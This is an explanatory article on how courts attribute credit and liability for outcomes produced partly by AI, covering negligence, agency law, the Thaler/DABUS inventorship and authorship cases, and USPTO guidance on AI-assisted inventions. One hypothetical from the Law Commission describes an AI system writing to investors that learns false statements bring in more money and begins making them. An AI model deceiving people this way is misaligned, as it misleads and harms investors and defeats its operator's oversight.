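# How courts decide who gets credit and who is responsible when AI contributes to an outcome

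## What does a court have to decide when AI took part?

Courts in many countries now hear disputes over outcomes that a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system produced together, such as an invention, a picture, a share trade, a road accident, a false statement about somebody, or unauthorized access to a computer. In each case a judge has to decide whose act it was. Lawyers call this attribution, which means treating an act, statement or result as belonging to a particular person or company. The rules for it are old and were written for human beings, or for companies that act through them. Judges now have to apply these rules to work that software did in part, and sometimes almost entirely.

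How hard the court's decision is depends on how much the software does on its own. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, while an AI agent takes actions itself, such as browsing, buying or running code, to complete a task someone gave it. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, gives the example of a person asking an AI agent for a holiday. The agent picks the place, compares hotels and books, perhaps negotiating the room price with the hotel's own AI agent.

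If the booking goes wrong, nobody can sue the software. Only a legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation such as a company, can hold rights and be sued. AI systems are not legal persons, though Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has spent years asking courts to accept one as an inventor and as an author. So a judge has to find a legal person behind the software or conclude that there is none.

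### Credit and responsibility

In disputes over credit, a person claims a right that the law gives to people who make things, such as a patent on an invention or the copyright in a picture, and the judge decides whether that person's contribution was enough. If nobody contributed enough, no right exists, and competitors are generally free to copy.

Other disputes are about responsibility. Someone has suffered a loss, or a prosecutor seeks punishment, and the judge looks at what the defendant did, controlled and knew. If no one is found responsible, the victim bears the loss. The Law Commission calls this a "liability gap" and thinks such gaps are more likely with highly autonomous systems, which are harder to predict and control. It also says that people already suffer plenty of harm for which no one is liable, and that a gap needs filling only if it defeats the purpose of liability.

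The same user has reason to describe the same software as a tool when claiming credit in one lawsuit and as an independent actor when avoiding blame in another. Judges need not accept either description. They can also consistently hold that a person did too little to own a result but enough to be responsible for it. For example, someone who types one line into a chatbot and publishes whatever comes back may not be the author of the text, but may still have to pay for a damaging falsehood in it.

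Contracts fall on both sides of this division because they give each party both a right and a duty. Whoever placed an order is entitled to the goods and owes the price.

### The concepts behind responsibility

A person is normally legally responsible only for harm they caused, and judges decide this in two steps. They first test for factual cause by asking whether the harm would have happened without the person's conduct. When a driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the cyclist would have got home if the driver had stopped. Judges then ask whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable. A broken leg is a foreseeable result of running a red light, but a fire at the cyclist's house that evening, because nobody was there to turn off the stove, probably isn't.

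AI makes both steps harder. If no one can explain why a system produced an output, it is hard to prove that a different choice by its maker would have prevented it, and the maker may argue that the output was too strange to foresee. The Law Commission gives the hypothetical example of a household robot that passes an enormous number of safety tests, then injures an infant for reasons no one can discover. English judges require the defendant to have foreseen only the kind of harm, not the exact mechanism, and a household robot could plainly hurt a baby. The family could still lose, because makers who took every reasonable precaution have not been careless. The Commission also has the opposite worry, that almost any harm AI does might count as foreseeable because everyone expects it to do unexpected things.

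Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care, as when a shopkeeper mops the floor, puts out no sign, and a customer slips. Under strict liability, the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness, so someone who keeps a tiger is liable for a mauling however good the cage was. Product liability is a maker's or seller's responsibility for a defective design, a manufacturing fault or a missing warning, as when a kettle's handle snaps off and the water scalds the person holding it. European countries, including Britain, adopted special product liability rules from the 1980s, partly because producers had become so remote from the people who used their goods. Under those rules, a victim who cannot practically sue the producer can sue the importer or, in some cases, the supplier. Lawyers in AI cases like product claims because they can argue about the product without having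 to address what anyone was thinking. They still disagree about whether software counts as a product.

Most crimes and some private claims require intention or knowledge, so the outcome can depend entirely on someone's state of mind. A witness who honestly misremembers, for example, does not commit perjury. The Law Commission imagines a company that lets an AI system write to investors, with no employee reading the messages. The system learns that false statements bring in more money and starts making them. Under the English offence that covers such statements, a prosecutor would have to show that the company knew they were false or was reckless, meaning that it was aware of the risk and unreasonably took it. Either could be hard to prove. Courts cannot observe intention directly, so they infer it from conduct. They also attribute it to corporations, which have no minds, as the law firm Jones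 Walker notes in discussing work by Gervais and Nay on AI and intent. How far courts will extend these practices to software is much less clear.

Vicarious liability is responsibility for a wrong that someone else committed. It usually applies to employers, and as the torts scholar Geistfeld (2024) explains, it covers only wrongs an employee commits within the scope of the job. An employer is liable if a delivery driver dents a parked car on the morning round, but not if the driver gets into a bar fight that night. The doctrine requires a wrong committed by a person, and an AI system is not a person, so a judge who wants to hold a company responsible for its software needs another legal basis.

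In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal, and can bind the principal in dealings with outsiders. If an office manager signs for new printers, for example, the firm owes the price. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, start from the definition in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, a private body whose work judges often cite. Under that definition, the relationship is consensual and the principal keeps a right of control. Both sides must also be persons, as Powell points out, and the Restatement's drafters treated a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. An AI agent is therefore not an agent in law, despite the name. Desai and Riedl would still use agency law as a list of harms to guard against, such as exceeding one's authority or serving someone else's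 interests, and have engineers build the safeguards into the software.

Finally, a court may have to divide responsibility for one harm among several parties by percentage, which is called apportionment. For example, a jury might find the driver 80 percent responsible for a $100,000 loss and the carmaker 20 percent. In some places the injured person can still collect the whole sum from either. Credit is not divided by percentage, so although a patented invention can have several inventors, each person either is an inventor or is not.

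### Developer, deployer, user

Several companies have usually worked on an AI system before it reaches anyone. The Law Commission counts seven stages, from gathering training data to monitoring the system in use, and a different company in a different country may handle each one. Three roles are enough to describe most disputes. The developer builds the AI system, the deployer puts it into service, and the user gives it a task.

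Suppose Ana runs a café and subscribes to an online purchasing service. The company behind the service, the deployer, runs its AI agent on a model licensed from a developer. Ana, the user, types an instruction to reorder forty boxes of the usual cups. The agent buys forty boxes of porcelain cups instead of paper ones, for $4,000, from a wholesaler that doesn't accept returns.

The wholesaler will name Ana as the buyer because Ana set the task, the money came from Ana's card, and the café's name was on the order. Under a provision of the U.S. Code that Congress enacted in 2000, nobody can defeat a contract solely because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The definition of an electronic agent covers programs that act "without review or action by an individual at the time". So Ana can't escape the contract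 merely because a machine clicked the button, but the provision contains no method for deciding whether the click is legally attributable to Ana.

Ana will reply that the purchasing company acted. Its engineers decided that the AI agent could spend $4,000 without showing anyone the basket. A human buyer who made the same careless mistake might owe Ana the money. Software can't owe anything, so her complaint is against the company that runs it, and that company's terms of service may well put the risk of errors on the customer.

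The purchasing company, in turn, will blame the developer, whose model took "the usual kind" to mean porcelain. This is a serious argument if the developer knew from its tests that the model mixed up product types and gave no warning. But the developer had never heard of Ana and played no part in setting the spending limit. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of English lawyers under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on AI liability. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does in that mode. However, the taskforce expects that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports.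 Neither position clearly settles who is liable when a model confuses two kinds of cup.

The three accounts agree on every fact but differ over which earlier human decision should count as the act. If the AI agent had designed a pattern for the cups that made the café famous, the same three parties would be arguing just as hard that the design was theirs. Small versions of the dispute over blame have already happened. Desai and Riedl cite a Washington Post columnist whose AI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs.

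### How much a ruling settles

The public hears about disputes like Ana's at every stage of a lawsuit, and reporters often describe an early order in the same words as a final one, even though the difference is important.

A final judgment from an appeals court carries the most weight, because judges generally follow precedent, the principles from earlier cases with similar facts and legal issues. According to the U.S. Courts' *Glossary of Legal Terms*, only the majority opinion can bind later courts. A federal appeals court in California binds federal trial judges in its own region but not in New York. German and Japanese judges are not formally bound by precedent in the American way, though in practice they mostly follow their highest courts. When the U.S. Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal, the lower court's ruling stands, but the justices have not endorsed it.

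A trial verdict settles one dispute on one set of evidence. In most American civil cases, the jury only has to find that a claim is more likely than not to be true, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Another jury may decide differently on similar facts, and the trial judge or an appeals court may reduce the award or throw it out.

Orders issued before trial are the easiest to over-read. When a judge refuses to dismiss a lawsuit, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, without finding that they are, and decides only that the law might then offer a remedy. A preliminary injunction, an order that holds things in place until trial, goes a little further, since the judge estimates who is likely to win. In *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981), a deaf graduate student had obtained a preliminary injunction that made the university pay for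 a sign-language interpreter. The university obeyed and the student graduated, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that a trial was still needed to decide who must bear the cost. The justices explained that judges issue such orders in haste and on incomplete evidence, and that finding a party likely to win does not decide the case in its favor. If an appeals court interprets a statute while reviewing such an order, trial judges in its region will normally follow the interpretation, but the facts must still be proved.

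Many cases end without a ruling on the main question. In a settlement, one side often pays and usually admits no fault, so an outsider learns little beyond what the parties thought the risk was worth. A guilty plea establishes that defendant's guilt, but because nobody argued the other side, it is uncertain whether the prosecutor's theory would have held up if the defendant had contested it. A defendant who pleads no contest faces the same sentence without making an admission that others can use against them in another case.

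Government agencies, such as patent and copyright offices, also publish guidance on how their staff will apply the law. This guidance may matter more to applicants than any judgment, at least until an unsuccessful applicant goes to court. Since 2024, American federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute simply because it is the agency's. Private experts' statements have no official force, but they can gain some when judges adopt them, as English judges have done with earlier statements by the UK taskforce, according to Legal IT Insider. The American Law Institute began a comparable project, *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, in October 2024, and its advisers were still meeting over a draft in June 2026.

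### One statute at a time

Even a final judgment seldom settles who acted for all legal purposes. Judges interpret the statute that the parties bring to them, and legislators chose different words for different purposes, such as "inventor", "author" and "driver". A single ordinary word can decide a case. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes how a federal appeals court, reviewing an injunction in Amazon v. Perplexity, read "whoever" in the American computer-intrusion statute to mean a person. On that reading, the shopper had "accessed" Amazon's site, not the AI company. Ana might therefore be the buyer of the porcelain cups in a contract case and the person who entered the wholesaler's website in a computer-access case, while a consumer regulator pursued the purchasing company over the same order.

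## Can the AI itself be the inventor, the author or the defendant?

Most of what courts have decided on this question comes from Stephen Thaler's lawsuits. Thaler and his collaborators, including the law professor Ryan Abbott, planned the patent cases as tests. They filed matching applications around the world, hoping to establish that an AI system can make an invention and that the system's owner can have the patent. Thaler also brought an American case about copyright in a picture. He lost almost everywhere, and most of the judges ruled against him without needing to decide whether a machine can have an idea.

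### What Thaler put on the forms

The patent applications named a system called DABUS as the inventor. The name is short for "device for the autonomous bootstrapping of unified sentience". In *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents* (2021), an Australian Federal Court judge described DABUS largely as Thaler had presented it. It consists of many small neural networks, each representing one concept. The network for money, for instance, learned from words such as "currency" and "capital". Random disturbances link the networks into new chains, and the system strengthens and keeps some of those chains. Thaler said this process had produced a new food or drink container and a new kind of light beacon for attracting attention in an emergency.

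Thaler filed in Britain in late 2018 and in the United States in July 2019. An international application in September 2019 led to the cases in Australia and Japan. On the British forms he stated that he was not the inventor. On the American ones, in the space for the inventor's last name, he wrote that artificial intelligence had generated the invention. The United States also requires inventors to swear an oath, so Thaler submitted one on behalf of DABUS, along with a document that purported to assign all the machine's rights to himself.

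In May 2019 Thaler applied to the U.S. Copyright Office to register "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", a picture generated by software he called the Creativity Machine. He listed the machine as the sole author and himself as the owner, and described the work as "Created autonomously by machine". He claimed the copyright on the basis of his "ownership of the machine", according to the Mass Law Blog's *D.C. Court of Appeals Reaffirms Human Authorship Requirement in Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025).

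One patent office, South Africa's, did accept DABUS as an inventor, but it registered the patent without examining it, according to the Japan Patent Attorneys Association's *DABUS Case in Japan Inventorship of AI Inventions* (2025). The registration is therefore poor evidence of what a South African judge would decide.

### "Inventor" and "author"

In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears American patent cases, decided that an AI cannot be an inventor by interpreting the word "individual". In 2011 Congress defined an inventor as "the individual" who invented or discovered something, but did not define "individual". The court relied on a Supreme Court decision that the word ordinarily means a human being unless Congress indicates otherwise. It found no such indication, since Congress used "himself or herself", not "itself", when describing the inventor's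 oath.

Thaler pointed to another section, under which "whoever" invents something may obtain a patent. The judges replied that "whoever" is a broader word that also covers companies, and that the section is subject to the rest of the Act, including the definition of an inventor. The same court had already held that a company cannot be an inventor, although it can own a patent. So legal personhood alone would not have made DABUS an inventor in the United States.

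The UK Patents Act uses a different phrase, "the actual deviser of the invention". In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), Lord Kitchin held for a unanimous UK Supreme Court that only a human being can be a deviser. He read the word in its ordinary sense and found that the rest of the Act was consistent with that reading. Under the Act, for example, inventors have a right to be named on the patent and can tell someone about an invention in confidence.

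Thaler won at first in Australia, where the Patents Act did not define "inventor". Justice Beach reasoned that it is an agent noun, a word for the person or thing that does something, like "dishwasher" or "computer", which once meant a human who did calculations. He found nothing in the Act that required a human inventor, and thought it unrealistic to insist on one when no human had done the inventing. "Why cannot our own creations also create?" he asked. But he said a machine could not apply for a patent or own one.

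Less than nine months after Thaler's victory, five judges of the Federal Court of Australia reversed it in *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022). They reasoned that an applicant must name the inventor to make clear that the applicant is entitled to the patent. They traced that entitlement back to an English statute of 1624, under which the Crown rewarded the "true and first Inventor", and concluded that it "lies in human endeavour". Lewis Silkin's *Australia clarifies its DABUS AI inventorship position* (2022) quotes this conclusion. Australia's highest court refused to hear a further appeal that November. Justice Beach was right that a dictionary can't settle the matter, but the patent office asks for the inventor's name in order to trace a right, and rights aren't traced back to machines.

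The American copyright case turned on a word that Congress hadn't defined either. In the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), Judge Millett went through the Copyright Act looking for what Congress assumed about authors:

- The copyright belongs to the author as soon as the work exists, so an author must be able to own property.
- It normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years.
- Some of the author's rights pass at death to a widow, widower or children.
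- Transferring a copyright takes a signature.
- Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions into one work.

Wherever Congress mentioned machines in the Act, it treated them as tools, with owners who maintain and repair them.

No single item on the list is a condition of being an author. The judges accepted that plenty of human authors have no children and that some can't sign their names. In the nineteenth century, copyright protected books written by married women, although the law barred the women from owning the copyright. The court relied on the Act as a whole.

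The court also relied on history. The Copyright Office had required a human author since 1973, and a commission that Congress created the following year concluded in 1978 that a computer, like a camera or a typewriter, is an "inert instrument" because it does only what someone directs it to do. The judges used this history to work out what Congress meant by "author" in 1976. For that purpose, it doesn't matter that the commission's description fits today's image generators poorly.

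### The farmer's calf and the employer's copyright

Thaler also argued that he should get the rights himself. In Britain he relied on accession, the rule by which a farmer who owns a cow also owns its calf. He owned DABUS, so he claimed to own what it produced. Lord Kitchin answered that accession applies when one physical thing produces another, and an idea for a container is not a physical thing. The Act also allows someone other than the inventor to get a patent only if their right traces back to the inventor, as an employer's does through an employee or a buyer's through a seller, and Thaler himself said that no person was the inventor.

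The Australian official who first rejected the application had found another flaw in Thaler's comparison of himself to the owner of a fruit tree. A tree's owner owns the fruit automatically, but Australian law requires a person in Thaler's position to derive title "from the inventor", so even a perfect analogy would not have met the test. In Japan, Thaler tried the civil-law version of the rule, under which the owner of a thing acquires its "fruits". The Intellectual Property High Court rejected this argument because DABUS was not a tangible thing that he could possess and own, according to AIPPI's *AI as an Inventor of Patents?*.

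For the picture, Thaler argued that the Creativity Machine was in effect his employee. American law treats an employer as the author of what an employee creates as part of the job, which is how a film studio can be the author of a film. Thaler reasoned that if companies could be authors without being human, a machine's employer could be one too. The Copyright Office's review board replied that he and the machine had no contract, and the trial judge said that the machine never had a copyright to pass on. The D.C. Circuit focused on the statute's wording that the employer is "considered" the author. The judges read this as moving a human creator's rights to the employer at the moment of creation, so there are no rights to move if no human created the work.

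All of these arguments depend on rules for deciding which of several possible owners has a right, and those rules don't help when the right never came into existence.

### Incentives, and who should change the law

Thaler's practical argument was that refusing patents on AI-generated inventions would discourage people from making and publishing them. Justice Beach agreed. The stated purpose of Australia's Act is to promote economic wellbeing through technological innovation, and he thought shutting out a whole class of good inventions would defeat that purpose. The Federal Circuit called the argument speculative and said it had no basis in the words of the statute.

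On copyright, Thaler worried that a ban on machine authors would discourage the people who build and run the machines. The D.C. Circuit gave two answers. The first, that machines don't respond to economic incentives, is true but doesn't address those who build and run them. The second is that these people can still claim copyright in works they make with AI's help, so they still have a reason to make them. How well this answers Thaler depends on how much help a person can accept from the software and still be the author, which the judges left open.

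Courts in Britain, Japan and the United States said that any change was a job for legislators. The UK Supreme Court stressed that it was not deciding whether inventions by autonomous machines ought to be patentable, and endorsed the view that Parliament would have to amend the 1977 Act before they could be patented. Judge Millett wrote that Congress and the Copyright Office would have time to deal with machines like Data, the android in *Star Trek*, when they arrived.

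Japan's patent office dismissed Thaler's application in October 2021. He argued there that "invention" should include things AI produces with no human involvement (Ishikawa and Hattori, 2025). The Tokyo District Court rejected this argument in May 2024. The Intellectual Property High Court also rejected it on January 30, 2025, holding that the Patent Act protects only inventions made by human beings. The Japanese software-law center SOFTIC (2026) reports that the Supreme Court's Second Petty Bench dismissed his final appeal on March 4, 2026. The dismissal made the High Court's judgment final, and that judgment contains the reasoning to consult, although headlines such as News Express' *Only humans can be patent inventors, court rules* credited the Supreme Court with the rule.

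Two days earlier, on March 2, the U.S. Supreme Court had declined to hear the copyright case. It had turned away the patent case in April 2023, so both appeals-court rulings stand. Thaler told the news site CNET that he saw the latest refusal as "a philosophical milestone rather than a defeat" (quoted in Currier, 2026, *A Long-Running AI Copyright Question Gets an Answer*).

### What Thaler conceded

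No court has tested whether DABUS did what Thaler said it did. The British and American patent offices accepted his account for the purposes of the lawsuits, and the UK Supreme Court pointed out that nobody had ever investigated it. In Australia, both sides agreed as a fact that Thaler was not the inventor. The comparison in IPwars' *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS* (2023) suggests that Australia's High Court was less comfortable taking his statements at face value. Even Justice Beach, who ruled for Thaler, thought that DABUS as described was only "semi-autonomous", and noted that people had helped with its early training.

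These concessions were essential to a test case about machine inventors, but they limit what the rulings decide. Lord Kitchin remarked that if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and called DABUS a tool, the outcome "might well have been different". The Federal Circuit likewise noted that it was not dealing with inventions people make with AI's assistance. Under American patent law, those depend on conception, the mental part of inventing, which a human must do.

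Thaler changed his argument about the picture too late. He twice told the Copyright Office that the work lacked "traditional human authorship". He first said in court that he had given the machine instructions and directed it. The trial judge refused to consider this because the lawsuit was reviewing the Office's decision on the facts Thaler had given it. On appeal, Thaler devoted only one sentence to the point, and the judges held that he had given it up. The opinion therefore leaves open whether a person who builds and uses an AI system is the author of what it generates, as Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's *Human Intelligence Still Required for Copyright Authorship, Circuit Court Rules* (2025) points out.

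Some readers think the court answered the question anyway. Judge Millett wrote that the author must be "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence", and a commentary, Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, infers that the rule will have little practical effect, since applicants need only put a human name on the form. I doubt the sentence supports that inference, because in the next paragraph the judge noted that the Copyright Office had refused to register AI-generated images even when a human was listed as the author, and said that such disputes had no bearing on Thaler's case. Another lawsuit, Allen v. Perlmutter, raises the issue directly.

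Two days after he lost in the UK Supreme Court, Thaler filed a new form in a related application that named him as inventor. He attached a statement that DABUS had conceived the invention independently and that he was not an inventor "under traditional criteria". In *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025), High Court deputy judge Michael Tappin held that the form was "obviously defective" because the attachment contradicted it.

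Thaler complained that he was being punished for honesty, since an applicant who named a human and kept quiet about the AI would have had no trouble. The judge agreed that this was "no doubt correct", and the patent office's own lawyer had told the Supreme Court much the same. British officials don't check who invented something. They rely on rival claimants to come forward, and there may be none if a machine did all the work. For now, the British rule mainly stops applicants who disclose that an AI was the inventor. Tappin suggested that a duty to disclose AI-generated inventions might be worth considering, but said that this was not a matter for him.

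He also declined to say how much a person must do. Thaler had proposed several possibilities, including training the system, causing it to produce the output, owning it, or being the first to see that the output was any good. Britain recognized no human inventor, but a Swiss court had accepted some of Thaler's proposals two months before. According to Tappin's summary, the Federal Administrative Court held in June 2025 that Thaler himself was the inventor, because he had supplied DABUS with data and training and had recognized its output as an invention. Germany's highest civil court had also found wording that allowed his name on the application.

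### Suing the software

Thaler wanted the law to recognize a machine so that he could benefit from what it produced. Someone harmed by an AI system who wants to sue the system itself cannot do so either, because software is not a legal person. It also has no money to pay damages.

People can sue companies, which have no bodies or minds, because legislators made companies legal persons with their own property and with officers who must respond to a court. Congress's general definition of "person" and "whoever", which the Federal Circuit consulted in the DABUS case, covers individuals, corporations, partnerships and several other kinds of organization, but does not mention machines. Some scholars propose making AI systems legal persons, but a judge cannot do that by reading the word "defendant" broadly.

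People with a complaint about a machine have long sued the business behind it. Around 1980 Dorothy Judd, a New York bank customer, sued Citibank for $800 after its records showed two cash-machine withdrawals from her account at times when she had been at work. Legal writers like to quote a remark from United States v. Athlone Industries, a 1984 federal appeals case, that robots cannot be sued. The robot was a defective baseball pitching machine, and the government was seeking penalties from the company responsible for it. Nobody had tried to sue the machine, so the remark was an aside and not a ruling.

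Maritime law comes closest to an exception. A repairer whose bill goes unpaid can sue the ship itself, and the court can order it sold to pay the bill. But this is a way to reach the owner's property, and an owner who wants to keep the ship has to appear in court to defend it.

If a company convinces a judge that its software acted entirely by itself, that does not give the victim anyone else to sue. The dispute returns to what the company should have done before it switched the software on.

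## How much must a person contribute to count as the inventor?

Unlike Thaler, most people who invent something with AI's help put their own names on the application, and patent offices rarely ask what they did. The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) presumes that the people named are the true inventors. Any challenge usually comes years later, from a competitor accused of copying. American judges then look for conception claim by claim. Claims are the numbered sentences at the end of a patent that define what its owner can stop others from making, using or selling. Each claim lists several elements, and a product infringes the claim only if it has all of them.

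### Conception

Judges define conception, in words taken from an 1890 treatise, as the formation in the inventor's mind of "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The idea must be a particular solution that the inventor has settled on, not just a research plan or a goal such as curing baldness. It must cover every element of the claim, so someone who thought of only four of five elements has not conceived the claimed invention. It must also be clear enough that a person with ordinary skill in the field could build the invention without extensive research.

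Nobody can observe what an inventor was thinking, and inventors in lawsuits have reason to remember events in their own favor. Judges therefore want evidence from the time of the invention, preferably a document that describes it in enough detail for a specialist to make it.

An inventor doesn't have to know that the invention will work. The Federal Circuit decided most of *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1994), a dispute about the AIDS drug AZT, on that basis. In late 1984 scientists at the drug company Burroughs Wellcome found that AZT, a known compound, was active against two mouse viruses of the same family as HIV. The company was not testing against live HIV, but Samuel Broder's team at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) could, using a special line of T-cells, the white blood cells that the virus destroys. On February 4, 1985 the company sent Broder a sample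 labeled only "Compound S". By February 6 it had drafted a patent application. Two weeks later Broder telephoned to say that the compound worked.

Barr and Novopharm, which wanted to sell cheaper versions of AZT, argued that Broder and his colleague Mitsuya were joint inventors. Barr had a license from the US government, which would have owned the two scientists' share of the patents. The companies said that Burroughs Wellcome had only hoped that AZT would work until the NIH result came in.

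The court disagreed. The draft application described the compound's structure, the doses and how to give it to a patient in enough detail for a specialist to follow. The company's scientists had therefore finished the mental part of inventing before Broder called. The court accepted that Broder and Mitsuya were more than a "pair of hands", since very few other people could have interpreted the results, but they had used their skill to confirm somebody else's finished idea. The outcome might have been different if the tests had gone badly and the company had needed a long period of experiment and revision, because that would have suggested that its idea was not yet settled.

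Five of the company's six patents survived on this reasoning. The sixth claimed the use of AZT to raise a patient's T-cell count. Broder and another NIH scientist had seen the count rise in the first trial on patients, and no document showed that the company's scientists had expected it. Broder testified that before that trial nobody knew whether T-cells could recover. An earlier drug, suramin, had acted against the virus but apparently hadn't restored them. Burroughs Wellcome replied that the rise was an obvious consequence of treating the disease. The majority said the issue was what the inventors actually had in mind, even if the rise would have been obvious to others, and sent the sixth patent back to the trial court. Judge Lourie dissented, comparing this to treating the use of aspirin for pain as one invention and aspirin's pain-relieving mechanism as another.

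AZT's structure was already known, which made conception easier to prove. To conceive a new chemical compound, a person must know both its structure and a way to make it. In Amgen v. Chugai, a 1991 case about a human gene, the court held that scientists who knew what the gene did but not its sequence had not conceived it. Someone who tells an AI system what a drug should do, without knowing what molecule it will produce, is in much the same position.

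### Sharing an invention

Several people can conceive an invention together, and they need not contribute equally or at the same time. To decide who qualifies, judges use the Pannu factors, which take their name from Pannu v. Iolab, a 1998 case. Each joint inventor must:

1. contribute significantly to the conception of the invention or, in some experimental fields, to the work that first makes it a reality;
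2. make a contribution that is not insignificant in quality when set against the whole invention;
3. do more than explain well-known ideas or the current state of the field to the real inventors.

A person who fails on any of these is not an inventor, but a single suggestion can be enough. VerHoef was designing a harness to help a dog walk and realized he needed a way to connect a cord to the dog's toes. Lamb, a veterinarian, suggested one. The Federal Circuit held in 2018 that Lamb was a joint inventor, even though VerHoef had been in charge of the project throughout. VerHoef could not have the patent because he had applied as the sole inventor.

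Today, VerHoef could ask a chatbot the same question. Whether he would then be the inventor of the whole harness depends on how the law treats a suggestion from software, and the USPTO has given two different answers.

### The two American guidance documents

The USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) applied the Pannu factors even to a person who had worked alone with an AI system. The office accepted that software might make contributions that would qualify a human as an inventor. It wanted to reward human ingenuity without letting people patent inventions that had required none, so it required a person to have contributed significantly to every claim.

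The office also explained that someone who only presents a problem to an AI system may not be an inventor, but that constructing a prompt to draw out a particular solution could be a significant contribution. Recognizing that an output is useful is not necessarily enough, but improving it can be, and in some situations a successful experiment with it can be too. Someone who trains a system for a specific problem may qualify, but someone who merely owns one does not. Under these principles, VerHoef would probably have kept his patent, since he had designed most of the harness and the chatbot would have supplied only the toe connection.

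In the USPTO's worked example *Developing a Therapeutic Compound for Treating Cancer*, Marisa, a professor, wants a drug that attaches to a mutated protein in prostate cancer. Raghu, an AI expert, runs about 20,000 known compounds through a prediction model, and Marisa picks the six with the highest scores. Naz, a postdoctoral researcher, makes them. The best one also attaches to the healthy form of the protein, which causes side effects, so Marisa and Naz work out how to change its structure. They are the inventors of the altered drug. Raghu isn't an inventor, because putting data into the required format and sorting the results took only ordinary skill. Lauren, the data scientist who trained the model, isn't one either, because Lauren trained it for general use, without Marisa's problem in mind.

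On November 28, 2025, the office withdrew all of its 2024 guidance. According to Jones Day's *USPTO Revises Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship* (2025), the change carried out President Trump's order to revise the previous administration's AI policies and signaled a more "pro-patent, pro-AI" approach. The replacement, the USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), applies the Pannu factors only between people. It treats an AI system as a tool, comparable to laboratory equipment or a research database, even when the system generates ideas. When a person works alone with AI, examiners therefore need only consider whether that person conceived the invention in the traditional sense.

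This is not obviously more generous. In 2024 a person could qualify by making a significant contribution and letting the software supply the rest. Now the person must conceive the complete idea. If a chatbot had suggested the toe connection to VerHoef, a strict judge could find that he had conceived only part of the harness.

But the office also repeated an old rule that inventors may "use the services, ideas, and aid of others". It cited an 1853 Supreme Court decision about Samuel Morse's telegraph, in which the justices saw no difference between learning from books and learning from conversation with experts. On that view, VerHoef has the whole idea in his mind once he reads the chatbot's suggestion and sees how it completes the harness. There is no human collaborator he should have named.

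This view is too broad because it would make an inventor of anyone who reads and understands a chatbot's answer. American judges have held that a person who gets an invention from somebody else and appreciates its value has not conceived it, and the patent office relied on one such case in 2024. But in those cases another human had done the inventing. The 2025 guidance does not cover a person who merely recognizes a good output, so examiners and applicants have to guess whether understanding the software's idea is enough.

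### A patent with no inventor

If the user's contribution isn't enough and the AI system supplied the decisive idea, the invention has no legal inventor. Under Thaler v. Vidal, software can't be an inventor. The user didn't conceive the invention, and the developer of a general-purpose model didn't know about the problem. Without an inventor there can be no valid patent, however useful the result, as the USPTO stated in 2024. Filing first in a country that accepts an AI inventor doesn't help, because the USPTO won't let an American application claim priority from a foreign one that names only a machine.

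People disagree about how often this happens. When the USPTO asked for comments in 2023, the American Intellectual Property Law Association replied that people still made the core inventive decisions. FICPI, an international federation of patent attorneys, thought AI was already becoming creative enough to produce patentable contributions when a person only gave it a problem. AI systems have become far more capable since then, which favors FICPI's view.

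In April 2026, the Federal Circuit's decision in *Fortress Iron, LP v. Digger Specialties, Inc* clarified the consequences of naming the wrong inventors, though the case did not involve AI. It concerned a cable railing sold as a ready-made panel. Matthew Sherstad, the owner of Fortress, had the idea, and an employee named Burt sketched it. The prototype's cables twisted when workers tightened them. Lin and Huang, who worked for a quality-control company in China, suggested changes that solved the problem. Fortress used the changes in the final design but named only Sherstad and Burt as inventors on the patents.

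This came to light after Fortress sued a competitor for infringement. Fortress agreed that Lin and Huang were joint inventors, found Lin and added him. But Huang had left his job in 2016 without giving a new address. Under the statute, a court can correct a patent's list of inventors only after notice and a hearing for "all parties concerned", and the judges held that Huang was one of them. Since Fortress couldn't reach him, it couldn't correct the patents, and both were invalid. Fortress argued that naming one true inventor should be enough, because the statute lets "whoever" invents something obtain a patent. Judge Lourie, this time writing for the whole panel, rejected this, writing that "'Whoever' does not mean less than all."

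Within two weeks of the ruling, the law firm Crowell & Moring applied it to AI in *Who Invented That?* (2026). Fortress might have saved its patents by finding Huang, but if a lawsuit reveals that software conceived the whole invention, there is no human inventor to find. The firm advised companies accused of infringement to investigate how the patent owner had used AI.

The comparison with Huang is limited because an AI system can't be a missing inventor. Inventors have to be individuals, so a patent isn't invalid just because software contributed to it. The accused company has to show that the people named on the patent did not conceive the claimed invention. American law requires clear and convincing evidence of that, a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases.

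Chat logs may well provide such evidence. The AZT judges had to work out what scientists had in mind from a draft application, a draft plan for the first trial on patients and expert testimony. A log could show who first mentioned the toe connection and exactly when. It could also protect an inventor who had described the whole harness before asking for help with the drawings. Fox Rothschild's *AI-Generated Inventions* advises inventors to keep detailed records of their own contributions as they work, and to consider keeping the invention as a trade secret if human conception would be hard to prove. Secrecy can suit a manufacturing process, but it does little to protect a pill that a competitor can buy and analyze. Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, argues that buyers should consider uncertainty over who invented something when they value it.

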